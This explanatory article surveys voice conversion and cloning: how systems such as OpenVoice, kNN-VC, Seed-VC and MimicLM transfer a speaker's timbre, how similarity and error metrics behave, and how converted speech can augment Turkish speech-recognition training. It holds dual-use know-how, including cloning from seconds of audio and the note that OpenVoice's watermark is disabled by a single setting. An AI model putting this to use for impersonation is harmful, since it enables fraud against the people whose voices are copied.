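# Voice conversion of synthetic speech with reference recordings, and how it transfers speaker identity

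## How voice conversion changes who seems to be speaking

Voice conversion changes whose voice a recording seems to be in while keeping its words. It needs two pieces of audio. The source speech supplies the words, and the reference recording is a clip, often only a few seconds long, of the person whose voice the output should take on (the reference speaker). The source speech can be a human recording, but it often comes from a text-to-speech (TTS) system, which turns written text into spoken audio. Developers convert synthetic speech to make a few ready-made voices sound like thousands of different speakers, and to build training and test data for other speech software. They also convert human recordings to hide who spoke. Voice conversion can also put a real person's recognisable voice on words that person never said, often without their consent.

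### From a typed sentence to a borrowed voice

*Voice Cloning*, a survey by Azzuni and El Saddik (2025), divides a typical text-to-speech (TTS) system into three modules. Text analysis determines how the words are pronounced. An acoustic model then sets the pitch, length and loudness of each sound and produces acoustic features, commonly a spectrogram (a map of the sound's energy at each frequency over time). A vocoder turns those features into a playable waveform. By default, the speech is in a stock voice that comes with the system.

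The audio now has words, prosody and timbre. Prosody is the delivery, including the overall pace, the rise or fall on "Leeds", and perhaps a short pause before "at nine". Timbre is the quality that distinguishes two voices saying the same words at the same pitch. A converter should replace the timbre and keep the words and prosody unchanged.

The converter in *Zero-VC* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses an encoder to turn the source speech into a sequence of feature vectors, one for every 20 milliseconds, that represent the sounds and their intonation. Another network reduces the whole reference recording to a single vector, giving more weight to the moments that best distinguish the voice. A decoder then generates new audio from the 20-millisecond features, shifting its intermediate values by an amount that depends on the reference vector. The output keeps the stock voice's words and phrasing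 but has an approximation of the reference speaker's timbre. Because the reference vector has no time axis, it can hardly carry the reference recording's pauses and emphases. OpenVoice, an open-source voice cloning system, also separates generating speech from changing its timbre.

The hard part of voice conversion is removing the source speaker's voice. *RT-VC* (2025) defines zero-shot conversion as conversion to a speaker who was absent from the training data, which requires separating speaker characteristics precisely from linguistic content. Some developers force the source features through a narrow bottleneck, such as a limited set of discrete speech units, but this removes prosody along with timbre. Li and colleagues instead disguised the voices in their training audio with an anonymiser, so that the decoder had to get the timbre from the reference recording.

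Voice cloning, in the broad sense of producing new speech in a particular person's voice, does not need source speech. Many TTS systems take text and a reference clip and produce speech in the reference speaker's voice. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Do Not Mimic My Voice*, note that such models can work from three seconds of audio. *VoxCPM2 Technical Report* (2026) compares two ways of using the clip. The model can use it only as a sample of the voice, placed before the text, or it can treat the clip and its transcript as the beginning of an utterance and continue it. Doing both at once gave the closest match to the speaker in all three parts of the benchmark.

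The useful length of reference audio seems to depend on the system. In *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models with a Single Zero-Initialised Layer* (2026), the likeness stopped improving at about four seconds of reference audio and was sharply worse with less than two. *Alania-2* (2026), on a Turkish TTS system, reports gains up to 20–30 seconds, but with longer references the speech itself broke down.

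For the user, the practical difference between conversion and direct cloning is the delivery. A direct cloner generates the prosody along with the sentence, and it can copy the speaker's manner from the reference clip as well as the timbre. With conversion, the prosody already exists before the reference clip is used. A developer can get "The train to Leeds leaves at nine" right once in a stock voice and then convert it to a hundred other voices with the same delivery, although none of those speakers would necessarily have said it that way.

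### Where identity lies in the signal

That trade-off matters because a speaker's identity depends on more than timbre. *Analyzing and Improving Speaker Similarity Assessment for Speech Synthesis* (Carbonneau, van Niekerk et al., 2025) separates anatomical cues to identity from behavioural ones. The size and shape of the vocal tract largely determine a person's timbre and pitch range, while behavioural cues such as rhythm, accent and pronunciation habits are learned. The converters described above mostly target the anatomical cues.

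In *Where Does Timbre Hide?*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to locate timbre in the signal. Timbre is hard to measure at scale, so they used speaker identity as a stand-in. If removing a component of the sound made speakers harder to tell apart, they inferred that it carried identity.

The first experiment tested how well a small neural network could identify a speaker from one frequency band at a time. On recordings of 100 English speakers, it was right 92.1% of the time with the 1–4 kHz band and 89.3% with the 4–8 kHz band. Even the 20–24 kHz band, at and beyond the upper edge of human hearing, gave 50.1%, far above chance. Next, 45 listeners rated the similarity of the voices in pairs of Mandarin recordings on a scale from 1 to 5.

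| What the two clips contained | Mean similarity rating |
|---|---|
| Same speaker, full recording | 4.44 |
| Same speaker, below 8 kHz only | 4.45 |
| Same speaker, below 4 kHz only | 3.81 |
| Same speaker, 1–4 kHz only | 2.92 |
| Different speakers, full recording | 2.29 |
| Same speaker, above 8 kHz only | 1.24 |
| Same speaker, 12–20 kHz only | 1.07 |

Removing the sound above 8 kHz did not make two clips of one person sound less alike. Keeping only the sound above 8 kHz made them sound less alike than two full recordings of different people. Zhou and colleagues caution that such narrow clips sound unnatural, which may account for some of the drop in similarity. Still, the gap is very large, and it shows that software can identify a speaker from audio in which people hear no resemblance.

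Every frequency component of a sound has a magnitude (how strong it is) and a phase (where it is in its cycle). A WavLM-based speaker-recognition model kept 81.6% of its ability to separate speakers when the phases were scrambled and the magnitudes left intact. It kept none of that ability when the magnitudes were scrambled instead.

In a further experiment, Zhou and colleagues combined one speaker's spectral envelope with another's pitch. In the source-filter account of speech, the vocal folds produce a buzz whose rate listeners hear as pitch, and the throat and mouth then strengthen some frequencies and weaken others. The spectral envelope is the broad outline that results. On a recognition model called ECAPA-TDNN, speech that kept only a person's envelope retained 79.3% of the original similarity to that person, against 26.2% for speech that kept only the pitch. With WavLM, the figures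 were much closer, at 92.4% and 82.0%. A converter that only shifted the pitch of the stock voice would therefore leave most of that voice's identity in place.

The last set of probes concerns source leakage, the traces of the source speaker that survive conversion. Many converters get their "content" features from large speech models trained on unlabelled audio, and designers hope that these features contain no information about the speaker. Zhou and colleagues trained simple classifiers on each layer of such models. With 98 Mandarin speakers, the classifiers identified the speaker 96.5–97.7% of the time from the early layers of WavLM and about 76% of the time from the last few. Replacing the features with discrete tokens did not fully remove the speaker information. Tokens from the final layer of HuBERT, a similar model, identified the speaker 40.7% of the time with a vocabulary of 50 tokens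 and 84.2% with 1,000. Choosing from a fixed list of known speakers, as these classifiers did, is easier than recognising a speaker who could be anyone, but the results show that the features still carry information about the speaker.

### Measuring a voice

To compare voices by machine, researchers use a speaker embedding, a list of numbers computed from audio that summarises whose voice it is. The network that computes it is a speaker encoder. The lists are long: Kunešová, Hanzlíček and Matoušek (2025), in *An Exploration of ECAPA-TDNN and x-vector Speaker Representations*, worked with embeddings of 192 and 512 numbers. The usual measure of speaker similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings *a* and *b*:

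cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

In a simplified example with two numbers per embedding, the reference recording is (3, 4), the stock voice is (4, −3) and the converted output is (4, 3). Each embedding has length 5. Embeddings that point in the same direction have a cosine similarity of 1, whatever their lengths. The stock voice and the reference have a similarity of 0. After conversion, the output's similarity to the reference is (4 × 3 + 3 × 4) / 25 = 0.96, and its similarity to the stock voice is (4 × 4 − 3 × 3) / 25 = 0.28. Conversion has brought the voice close to the reference, but the output still slightly resembles the stock voice.

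A speaker verification system accepts two recordings as the same person if their similarity exceeds a threshold. A low threshold lets impostors through, and a high one rejects genuine speakers. The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where these two mistakes are equally common. If 5 in 100 impostor pairs pass and 5 in 100 genuine pairs fail, the EER is 5%. Random guessing would give an EER of 50%.

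Whether a high EER is desirable depends on the application. A bank that verifies callers by voice wants it near zero. *The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge* (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses it to score anonymisation, where a higher rate means that an attacker has more trouble identifying the speaker. Carbonneau and colleagues explain that speech synthesis researchers often use a verifier to separate synthetic clips from genuine ones of the same person, so an EER of 50% means that the two are indistinguishable to that verifier.

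A converter must also preserve the words. Word error rate (WER) is the number of substituted, missing and added words in a transcript, divided by the number of words spoken. If a speech recogniser transcribes the example sentence as "The train to leave leaves nine", it has substituted one of the seven words and dropped another, which gives a WER of about 29%. Some errors come from the recogniser itself. Kim and colleagues measured a WER of 2.2% on genuine recordings, so 2.5% for synthetic speech is close to the lowest score that could be expected.

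Listener ratings remain the check on all of this, but listening tests differ. In *SSL-GMMVC* (2026), raters heard a real clip of the target speaker and then a converted clip with different words. They scored similarity from 1 to 4 and, separately, naturalness from 1 to 5. Kunešová and colleagues used a 0–100 scale on which 50 meant an even chance that the two voices belonged to one person, and told listeners to ignore sound quality. *Factorized Self-Supervised Speech Tokenization* (2026) also uses a 0–100 scale, but its wording covers recording conditions as well, and a score of 40–60 means "a family member or a good impression".

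Similarity ratings can depend heavily on how the question is worded. Kim and colleagues asked 25 people to rate similarity from 1 to 5, taking account of speaking style, acoustics and background noise as well as the voice. Clips from Voicebox, a direct-cloning model, averaged 4.47 for similarity to the reference clip, while genuine recordings of the same speakers averaged 3.70. The clones cannot have been more like the speakers than the speakers themselves, so they probably also reproduced the sound of the particular recording, which raters had been told to consider.

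### Why a converter needs two similarity scores

A converter that left the source speech unchanged would have an excellent WER and perfect prosody, but measuring similarity to the reference recording would reveal the failure. High similarity to the reference does not guarantee that the source voice is gone, so Li and colleagues also measure similarity to the source speech, where lower is better.

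In the Zero-VC paper's test on about 1,000 pairs of recordings, the output of an existing converter, Seed-VC-Small, scored 0.415 for similarity to the reference speaker and 0.402 for similarity to the source speaker, which put it roughly halfway between the two. Zero-VC scored 0.521 and 0.171, and listeners also rated it closer to the reference speaker (3.88 against 3.62). Removing the source voice tends to remove some of the articulation too, and Zero-VC's output had more word errors (3.96% against 2.47%).

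The harm from traces of the source voice in converted speech depends on whose voice it is. Traces of a stock voice make the output sound less like the target speaker, and they may make a supposedly varied set of speakers sound similar, but they don't reveal anyone's identity. If the source is a person disguising their voice, the traces are evidence of who that person is. *Expose Your Disguise* (2026) tests a method for recovering the source speaker's identity from converted speech.

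### What a score of 0.6 means

Raw similarity scores mean little without reference values, which Kim and colleagues provide for LibriSpeech, a widely used collection of English audiobook readings. They drew 100 random pairs of clips by the same speaker and 100 by different speakers, then computed each pair's similarity with an encoder built on WavLM. The same-speaker pairs averaged 0.66, with the middle half between 0.57 and 0.76. The different-speaker pairs averaged 0.09, with the middle half between 0.02 and 0.17.

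On this scale, two real recordings of the same person score well below 1, and a quarter of such pairs score below 0.57. Voicebox clones made from three-second prompts averaged 0.649 on the same collection, about as close to the reference as another real recording of the speaker would be. Audiobook clips by one reader often share a microphone and a reading style, which may raise the same-speaker average above that of everyday recordings.

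That scale applies only to that encoder. Zhou and colleagues used another WavLM model, and in their test of emotional speech, different speakers averaged 0.644 and the same speaker 0.899. A score of 0.65, typical of the same speaker on the first encoder, is therefore typical of different speakers on the second. Kunešová and colleagues ran the same recordings through four encoders and found average distances between different speakers (one minus the similarity) from 0.346 to 0.849. They state that values from different encoders cannot be compared. Comparing scores across papers can therefore mislead readers. For example, the survey by Azzuni and El Saddik lists the cloning model VALL-E at 0.89, 0.58 and 0.47 on LibriSpeech in different papers, whose test set-ups also varied. *Acoustic and perceptual differences between standard and accented speech* (2026) uses five encoders to check whether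 a result holds across all of them.

Even with a single encoder, the score depends on more than the voice. Carbonneau and colleagues divided each speaker's recordings into two groups and tested whether seven encoders could tell the groups apart. A random division gave an EER of about 50%, as expected when both groups come from the same person. When one group held the short clips and the other the long clips, the EER fell to between 30% and 39%, so the encoders were partly responding to length. When they compared clean clips with noisy copies, white noise 20 decibels below the speech lowered the EER to between 15% and 38%, and noise as loud as the speech lowered it to 10% or less. A filter that changed the balance of treble and bass, without altering who people would hear, lowered one encoder's EER to 7%, and the reverse filter lowered it to 1%.

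Clean, studio-like converted speech is often compared with a reference recording from someone's phone. Carbonneau and colleagues recommend synthesising the texts spoken in the genuine recordings so that the lengths match, and checking noise levels in both the synthetic and genuine speech. In their filter test, correcting the tonal balance before scoring brought the rates back to between 44% and 50%.

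They also found that average pitch and measures of voice quality could be predicted well from the embeddings, but speaking rate, the length of sounds and variation in pitch could not. A converter that combines the reference speaker's timbre with a stock voice's rhythm therefore scores only slightly lower on the standard measure, even if a friend of the speaker would notice the difference at once.

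A more accurate verifier does not obviously agree better with listeners. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Automated Voice Similarity by Shifting from EER to Embedding Geometry*, trained encoders under 35 conditions and compared their scores with human ratings of how alike different speakers sound. The correlation between an encoder's EER and its agreement with listeners was only 0.07. The training objective mattered far more. Changing it on one encoder raised agreement from 0.11 to 0.41 while the EER stayed at 1.47%. The study deliberately left out same-speaker pairs, so it does not undermine the scores' ability to broadly separate same-speaker from different-speaker pairs. But when two converters score 0.50 and 0.52 against the same reference, the scores are weak evidence of which one a listener would find closer.

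## OpenVoice: generating speech first and adding the speaker's voice afterwards

OpenVoice uses one model to generate speech in a stock voice, with the desired language and delivery, and another to change only the timbre. Researchers at MIT, Tsinghua University and the company MyShell built it. An internal version ran MyShell's voice-cloning service from May to October 2023, and people used it tens of millions of times. Qin, Zhao and colleagues (2023) described the system publicly that December in *OpenVoice*. They acknowledged taking the structure of both models from earlier work. Their contribution was to divide the task between the two models in this way.

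### One model for delivery, another for timbre

Separating speech generation from voice conversion makes the training data easier to collect. A single model that could speak in anyone's voice, with any emotion, in several languages would ideally learn from labelled recordings of thousands of people, each speaking with every emotion in every language. Such a collection would be very hard to assemble. Teaching emotion to a model with only one speaker is much easier, and Qin and colleagues say this takes about 10,000 short labelled clips. Teaching timbre takes many speakers, but their clips need no emotion labels.

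For the first step, the researchers adapted an existing TTS model called VITS and trained it on 30,000 sentences from four people: an American and a British speaker of English, a Chinese speaker and a Japanese speaker. The sentences lasted seven seconds on average, for a total of about 58 hours of speech. The English and Chinese recordings had emotion labels. A user chooses one of the four stock voices to set the language and accent, and a label to set the emotion. "The train to Leeds leaves at nine" can therefore sound British and cheerful before the reference recording is used. A commercial TTS service or a person reading the sentence aloud can also replace this base model.

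The converter was trained on 300,000 clips from 20,000 people, about 15 per person. Around 180,000 were in English, and 60,000 each were in Chinese and Japanese.

### Removing one timbre and inserting another

The converter starts with an encoder, which turns the spectrogram of the stock-voice audio into a sequence of features, Y. These features still contain the sounds, the delivery and the timbre. A separate network reduces a whole recording to a single timbre vector. It produces *s* from the stock-voice audio and *r* from the reference recording.

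Next comes a normalising flow, a network whose every layer can run backwards. Run forwards with the stock voice's vector, the flow turns Y into Z, which should keep the sounds and the delivery but lose the timbre. Run backwards with the reference speaker's vector, it turns Z into new features, Y′:

Z = *f*(Y, *s*)

Y′ = *f*⁻¹(Z, *r*)

A decoder then generates the waveform from Y′.

The layers can run backwards because each one makes a change that is easy to undo. A layer splits the features into two halves, *a* and *b*. It leaves *a* alone and shifts *b* by an amount *m*, which a small network computes from *a* and the timbre vector:

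*b*′ = *b* + *m*(*a*, *s*)

Since *a* has not changed, the same small network can compute the same shift again, and subtracting it recovers *b* exactly. Subtracting the shift for the reference speaker gives a different result:

*b*″ = *b*′ − *m*(*a*, *r*)

Suppose *b* is 5, and the shift is −2 for the stock voice and −4 for the reference speaker. The forward pass gives 5 − 2 = 3, and the backward pass gives 3 + 4 = 7. The next layer swaps the roles of the two halves, so by the end all the features have changed.

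### How phonetic symbols drive out timbre

The flow learns in training to remove timbre in particular, which this arithmetic does not guarantee. Software converts the transcript of each training clip into the International Phonetic Alphabet (IPA), and a network turns the symbols into features. Because these features come from text alone, they contain no information about the speaker. An alignment algorithm then stretches them in time so that each symbol covers the part of the clip where the speaker pronounces it. The training objective penalises any difference between the stretched phonetic features and Z.

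If a child and a man with a deep voice both say "nine", the phonetic features for the two clips are the same apart from timing, and Z has to come close to them in both cases. The timbre vector describes much of what differs between the clips, so the flow can meet the target by learning to subtract what each kind of voice adds. A second training objective keeps the encoder from discarding the timbre before Y reaches the flow, by requiring the decoder to reconstruct the original clip directly from Y.

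The phonetic features contain no emotion either, so the same penalty also pushes the flow to remove emotion. Qin and colleagues tried to prevent this by giving the flow only the timbre vector, with no information about style or language. When they converted 1,000 clips with varied emotions, accents and rhythms, the styles survived, though in rare cases the emotion came out slightly flatter. This is probably because the timbre vector of an angry sentence also contains some of the anger, which the flow then removes. To address this, they replaced that vector with the average of the vectors from several sentences that the same stock speaker had delivered with different emotions.

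They also tried two other ways of removing the timbre. Features from the HuBERT speech model lost the emotion and accent as well, and a narrow bottleneck left some of the timbre in place. The flow avoids losing emotion and accent because it is invertible, so Y can be rebuilt exactly from Z and the vector *s*. However, any trait of the stock voice that is missing from *s* can stay in Z and come out in the converted speech.

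OpenVoice also omits the reference speaker's accent and manner of speaking by design. If the reference speaker is from Glasgow and the stock voice has a southern English accent, the output has the reference speaker's timbre but the southern English accent. However, the system can generate speech in a person's voice in a language that person does not speak. Because IPA symbols are not tied to one language, the converter can handle languages absent from its 300,000 training clips, and a developer can add a language with only a base model that generates speech in it.

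OpenVoice is fast because it generates all parts of the audio in parallel. On a single GPU, the base model and converter together ran 12 times faster than real time, taking about 85 milliseconds to generate each second of speech.

### Audio samples in place of scores

Qin and colleagues published no numerical comparison with other systems. They argued that research groups train and test on different recordings, which makes their scores hard to compare, and that almost any system does well on a test set full of average-sounding voices. Both points are reasonable, but running several systems on one varied test set would have avoided most of these problems. The abstract also claims, without giving performance figures, that OpenVoice performs better than commercial services costing tens of times more.

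Instead, the researchers offered audio samples on a demonstration page, MyShell's *OpenVoice*. For two reference recordings, it presents clips from OpenVoice next to clips from two other cloning systems, XTTS-v2 and VALL-E X. Listeners can judge the clips themselves, but two examples picked by a system's own developers are weak evidence of how it usually performs.

The reference speakers in the test set were celebrities, game characters and anonymous individuals, covering both distinctive and ordinary voices. Recordings of celebrities are plentiful and listeners know how they sound, which makes them convenient for testing but also easy to impersonate.

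*MimicLM* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) later supplied the missing figures. It tested OpenVoice V2, the 2024 version, on English recordings from Seed-TTS-Eval, a standard benchmark for voice cloning and conversion. OpenVoice V2's output had a similarity of 0.424 to the reference speaker and a word error rate of 4.15%. Seed-VC, a newer converter, did better on both measures, with 0.587 and 3.25%. OpenVoice V2's output was clean, tying for the best score on an automatic measure of overall audio quality, but it was not especially close to the target voice.

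For the English part of the same benchmark, *TTSonic* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports an average similarity to the reference speaker of 0.09 for the source recordings before conversion, and an average of 0.734 between two genuine recordings of the same person. OpenVoice V2's score of 0.424 is therefore roughly halfway between the two.

### Adding the step to any synthesiser

Because the converter works on finished audio, a developer can attach it to almost any TTS system. Coqui, an open-source speech toolkit, has a built-in function for this. An example in its *Voice conversion* documentation loads a German TTS model that has a single voice, then makes one call with a sentence and two clips of the target speaker. The toolkit generates the sentence in the model's own voice and passes it through the FreeVC converter. Coqui also includes kNN-VC, a converter that works best with at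 least one to five minutes of the target's speech, and both versions of OpenVoice.

The toolkit can also store a target voice under a name the developer chooses, so calls after the first need only the name, not the recording. According to the documentation, the extra conversion step is unnecessary for models that clone a voice directly during text-to-speech, such as XTTS.

In Coqui's adaptation of OpenVoice, the conversion takes only four statements of code once the two timbre vectors exist. They encode the source speech, run the flow forwards with the source speaker's vector, run it backwards with the target speaker's vector, and decode the result.

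Qin and colleagues published the OpenVoice code in 2023 with a readme file that ruled out commercial use but announced a plan to allow it. In April 2024, MyShell released *OpenVoice V2* (2024) and put both versions under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, modify and sell the software. V2 also improved the audio quality through a different training strategy and supported six languages: English, Spanish, French, Chinese, Japanese and Korean.

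OpenVoice's own code uses a tool called WavMark to add a watermark to converted speech by default. The watermark is a faint pattern in the sound that people cannot hear but software can read as a short message. According to WavMark's *AI-based Audio Watermarking Tool* page, the mark survives ten common kinds of interference, including added noise, MP3 compression and changes of speed. However, a single setting in OpenVoice turns watermarking off, and the code leaves clips of less than about a second unmarked. Coqui's adaptation had no watermarking step.

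According to the 2023 readme, MyShell can recognise audio from OpenVoice with or without the watermark. That would help with audio from users who had switched the watermark off, but this is the company's own claim about its product, and an outsider who receives a suspicious clip cannot run the check.

### Converters in 2026

Newer converters take more from the reference recording than OpenVoice did. *X-VC* (Zheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), designed for live use, gives the converter both a single speaker vector and the reference clip's full moment-by-moment spectrogram. The vector keeps the identity steady across the sentence, and the spectrogram supplies fine acoustic detail. In a test on Chinese speech, both contributed to speaker similarity, which fell from 0.72 to 0.61 when the researchers removed the vector, and to 0.66 when they left the spectrogram features fixed instead of letting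 the network adjust them alongside the source speech.

X-VC processes speech in short chunks. It needs 240 milliseconds of audio before it can produce output and takes another 58 milliseconds to compute each chunk on a consumer graphics card, so the total delay is about 0.3 seconds. Fifteen listeners rated its streaming output for similarity to the reference speaker on a scale from 1 to 5. It averaged 3.98 in English and 3.89 in Chinese, compared with 3.56 and 3.38 for Seed-VC.

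Training has also changed since OpenVoice, whose converter was trained on one speaker at a time and never on turning one person's speech into another's. Training on that task requires pairs of clips in which two people say the same words, and such recordings are scarce. Zheng and colleagues made their own pairs, using Seed-VC to produce about 20,000 hours of converted speech. A converter trained to reproduce synthetic speech may also learn its flaws.

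Feng and colleagues reduced that risk by reversing the roles. To train MimicLM, they took a real recording of one person and had a TTS model speak the same words in another voice. The synthetic version became the source speech, a second real recording of the first person became the reference, and the original recording became the target, so MimicLM learned to produce real human speech. They used a speech recogniser to discard the third of the pairs whose wording differed too much, which left 8.5 million English examples. Smaller experiments suggest that the reversal helped only modestly. It raised similarity from 0.547 to 0.555 and improved audio quality, but word errors rose from 18.25% to 20.69%. To reduce these errors, the researchers had the model predict the text as it generated the audio, then trained it further, favouring the more accurate of its own outputs.

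MimicLM also abandons OpenVoice's separation of style from timbre. It copies the reference speaker's accent and manner as well as their voice, which its developers call voice imitation. Listeners gave it 4.71 out of 5 for naturalness and 4.62 for speaker similarity. Vevo, another imitation system, received 3.85 and 4.32, although it scored higher than MimicLM on the automatic similarity measure (0.652 against 0.601). Imitation is less accurate because changing the rhythm of a sentence makes it harder to keep every word. MimicLM's word error rate on the benchmark was 8.25%, about twice that of OpenVoice V2. A developer who had carefully set the delivery of the Leeds announcement in a stock voice would also lose that delivery.

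In an experiment by Feng and colleagues with real reference recordings, MimicLM's word error rate was 3.63% when the source speech was synthetic and 13.81% when it was real. MimicLM had trained mostly on synthetic sources, which explains part of the gap. But Vevo, which had trained on real speech, also had a lower error rate with synthetic sources (13.90%) than with real ones (17.99%). Stock voices articulate clearly and have little background noise, which probably makes them easier to convert.

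Training does not require generated pairs, however. TTSonic, a speech model from ByteDance, used none, and in Zhang and colleagues' comparison it scored higher than X-VC for similarity in both English and Chinese. An automatic predictor of naturalness ratings gave TTSonic's English output 4.05 out of 5, against 3.26 for X-VC. TTSonic first converts the source speech into 25 discrete tokens per second, using an encoder trained to keep the information needed for speech recognition. A decoder then renders the tokens in the target voice. This is similar to OpenVoice's method, with the tokens in place of Z.

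### Direct cloning has overtaken conversion on similarity

The table gives results on the English part of Seed-TTS-Eval. Feng and colleagues used only clips longer than four seconds, so small differences between their figures and the others mean little. Seed-VC has similar scores in both papers (0.587 and 0.57), which suggests that larger differences are real.

| System | Method | Similarity to reference | Word error rate | Reported by |
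|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVoice V2 | Conversion of timbre | 0.424 | 4.15% | Feng and colleagues |
| MimicLM | Conversion of timbre and style | 0.601 | 8.25% | Feng and colleagues |
| X-VC | Conversion of timbre | 0.62 | 3.10% | Zhang and colleagues |
| TTSonic | Conversion of timbre | 0.67 | 3.20% | Zhang and colleagues |
| TTSonic | Direct cloning | 0.717 | 1.66% | Zhang and colleagues |
| FireRedTTS3 | Direct cloning | 0.772 | 1.64% | Zhang and colleagues |
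| Auk | Direct cloning | 0.788 | 1.02% | Zhang and colleagues |
| Genuine recordings | None | 0.734 | 2.14% | Zhang and colleagues |

TTSonic's two rows are the most informative comparison because the same model did both jobs. In direct cloning, a language model generates the tokens from text and the decoder adds the voice, while in conversion the tokens come from an existing recording. Direct cloning produced about half as many word errors, probably because it started from the correct text and did not have to recover the sounds from audio. Its higher similarity may come partly from the reference clip's spectrogram, which the decoder can use in direct cloning but did not use in conversion. In Chinese, both similarity scores were 0.78 to two decimal places.

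The best direct cloners get higher similarity scores than genuine recordings of the same person, probably because they also copy the sound of the reference clip, as the Voicebox clones do. Their developers credit the high scores partly to avoiding discrete tokens. *FireRedTTS3* (2026) attributes its similarity to continuous features, which keep acoustic detail that tokens lose.

*JoyAI-Voice 2.0* (2026), from the retailer JD.com, also uses continuous features, and adds a final stage of training that rewards the model for accurate words and for similarity to the reference speaker. Accuracy counts five times as much as similarity at first, and the ratio is later reversed. The system's error rate averaged 2.51% across the benchmark's three parts, one of which contains deliberately difficult Chinese sentences. Rewarding similarity in training makes the similarity score harder to interpret, since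 a model can learn to raise the score a speaker encoder gives it in ways that listeners don't notice. Scores also depend on the encoder, and *Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS* (2026) reports that two common ones often rank the same systems differently.

The benchmark also consists of short sentences, and direct cloners are less dependable outside such conditions. Jin, Liao and colleagues (2026) tested 18 open-source cloning systems, including OpenVoice, on harder material in *RVCBench*. Word errors rose in every system when the text was long, and in most when it contained typing mistakes or mixed languages. Such errors can arise separately in every directly cloned voice. A developer using conversion can correct them once in the stock-voice audio, though the converter can still add errors.

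## Turning two stock voices into 1,281 to train a speech recogniser

Speech recognisers learn from recordings paired with transcripts. Recordings of real customers are expensive to collect and transcribe, so a company may have a TTS system read out text instead. The system can produce as much speech as the company wants, but only in a few stock voices. Voice conversion can add others cheaply. Matching a reference speaker closely matters less here than in voice cloning, because the aim is a recogniser that makes fewer mistakes with real people.

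### A test on Turkish bank calls

Ozkose and Haznedaroglu (2026), in *Enhancing Speech Recognition through Text-to-Speech and Voice Conversion Augmentation*, tried this on Turkish calls to bank call centres. They used Microsoft's Azure service to turn transcripts of real calls into 20 hours of speech in two stock voices, EmelNeural and AhmetNeural. They then converted this speech into voices from a pool of 1,281 people who had read English audiobooks for LibriSpeech. To save time, they converted the clips in batches of 100, using one randomly chosen reader for each batch.

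The researchers started with a recogniser trained on English. They fine-tuned it separately on the real calls, on the Azure speech and on the output of three converters, and tested each version on 5 hours of real calls. In another experiment, they added both the Azure speech and its converted version to the real calls.

| Speech used for training | WER when used alone | WER when added to 20 hours of real calls |
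|---|---|---|
| Real calls | 34.40% | – |
| Azure speech, unconverted | 97.10% | Not tested |
| Azure speech converted by kNN-VC | 83.06% | 28.98% |
| Azure speech converted by vec2wav 2.0 | 78.42% | 28.65% |
| Azure speech converted by Seed-VC | 75.53% | 32.30% |

The recogniser trained on the two stock voices got almost every word wrong, even though it had learned from the wording of real calls. Conversion with Seed-VC closed about a third of the gap between the stock voices and real speech. The recogniser trained on converted speech still made three errors for every four words, which makes its transcripts useless, but some of the wrong words were nearly right. Turkish uses suffixes for much of what English says in separate words, and one wrong suffix makes the whole word count as an error. The character error rate fell from 80.18% to 43.97% with conversion.

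The 20 hours probably contained far fewer than 1,281 voices. At 100 clips per voice, using every reader once would take about 128,000 clips, which would have to average only 0.56 seconds each to fit in 20 hours. If the clips averaged five seconds, there would be 14,400 clips in 144 batches, with at most 144 voices. The figure of 1,281 seems to be the number of readers available for the random draw.

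In another set of runs, the researchers applied each converter five times, probably to make five converted copies of the speech with newly drawn voices. This lowered WER only slightly, to 73.99% with Seed-VC, 75.77% with vec2wav 2.0 and 82.25% with kNN-VC.

The results with real calls are harder to interpret. Adding synthetic speech to 20 hours of calls lowered the error rate by up to 5.75 percentage points, but nobody trained a recogniser on the real calls plus the unconverted Azure speech. Some or all of the improvement may come from the Azure speech itself rather than the conversion. Seed-VC was the best converter when its speech was used alone and the worst when it was combined with real calls. The study gives no margins of error, and this reversal suggests that differences of a few points between converters may be due to chance.

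The benefit depended heavily on how much real speech was available. With 10 hours of real calls, adding the Azure speech and its Seed-VC version cut WER from 58.71% to 46.56%. Adding ten more hours of real calls instead cut it to 34.40%, about twice the improvement. With 50 hours of real calls, the synthetic speech made almost no difference (WER was 25.48% without it and between 25.19% and 25.47% with it).

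### How the three converters work

Ozkose and Haznedaroglu's descriptions of kNN-VC and Seed-VC conflict with the systems' own papers. They say that kNN-VC typically matches older, hand-designed acoustic features, and that Seed-VC is built on architectures such as generative adversarial networks or variational autoencoders.

kNN-VC has no trained conversion model at all. Baas, van Niekerk and Kamper (2023), in *Voice Conversion With Just Nearest Neighbors*, pass both recordings through WavLM, which produces one vector of 1,024 numbers for every 20 milliseconds of sound. Vectors for the same speech sound tend to lie close together, whoever is speaking. For each vector in the source speech, kNN-VC finds the four closest vectors in the reference recording and puts their average in its place. A vocoder then turns the new sequence into audio. To convert the word "nine", the system in effect rebuilds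 each "n" from the moments when the reference speaker made a similar sound.

The vectors come from WavLM's sixth layer, an early layer whose output contains a lot of information about the speaker. This does little harm because kNN-VC discards the source vectors and builds the output entirely from the reference speaker's. Baas and colleagues first tried later layers, which represent the words better, but found that pitch and loudness were worse.

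The drawback of this simple method is that the reference recording has to contain all the necessary sounds. With less than 30 seconds of reference audio, kNN-VC did worse than more complex converters. In *One-Step Voice Conversion by Learning kNN Transport in WavLM Space*, Selitskiy (2026) has since trained a small network to imitate the matching step, which substantially reduced word errors. English audiobooks of any length also lack some Turkish vowels, such as "ö" and "ı". kNN-VC has to build these from the nearest English sounds, which may be one reason it came last when the converted speech was used alone.

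Seed-VC, like Zero-VC, was trained on audio with altered voices. In *Zero-Shot Voice Conversion with Diffusion Transformers*, Liu (2024) used OpenVoice V2 to change the voice in each clip and extracted the content features from the altered version. The network learned to reconstruct the original clip from these features, a speaker embedding and an unaltered segment of the same clip.

The network generates a spectrogram by starting with random noise and changing it in small steps:

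d*x*/d*t* = *v*(*x*, *t*, *c*)

Here *x* is the unfinished spectrogram, *t* runs from 0 (noise) to 1 (speech), and *c* stands for the content features and the speaker embedding. The network computes *v*, the direction and speed of the change at each moment. During conversion, it also takes the whole reference recording as input. Without the recording, speaker similarity fell from 0.868 to 0.795, while the word error rate stayed the same.

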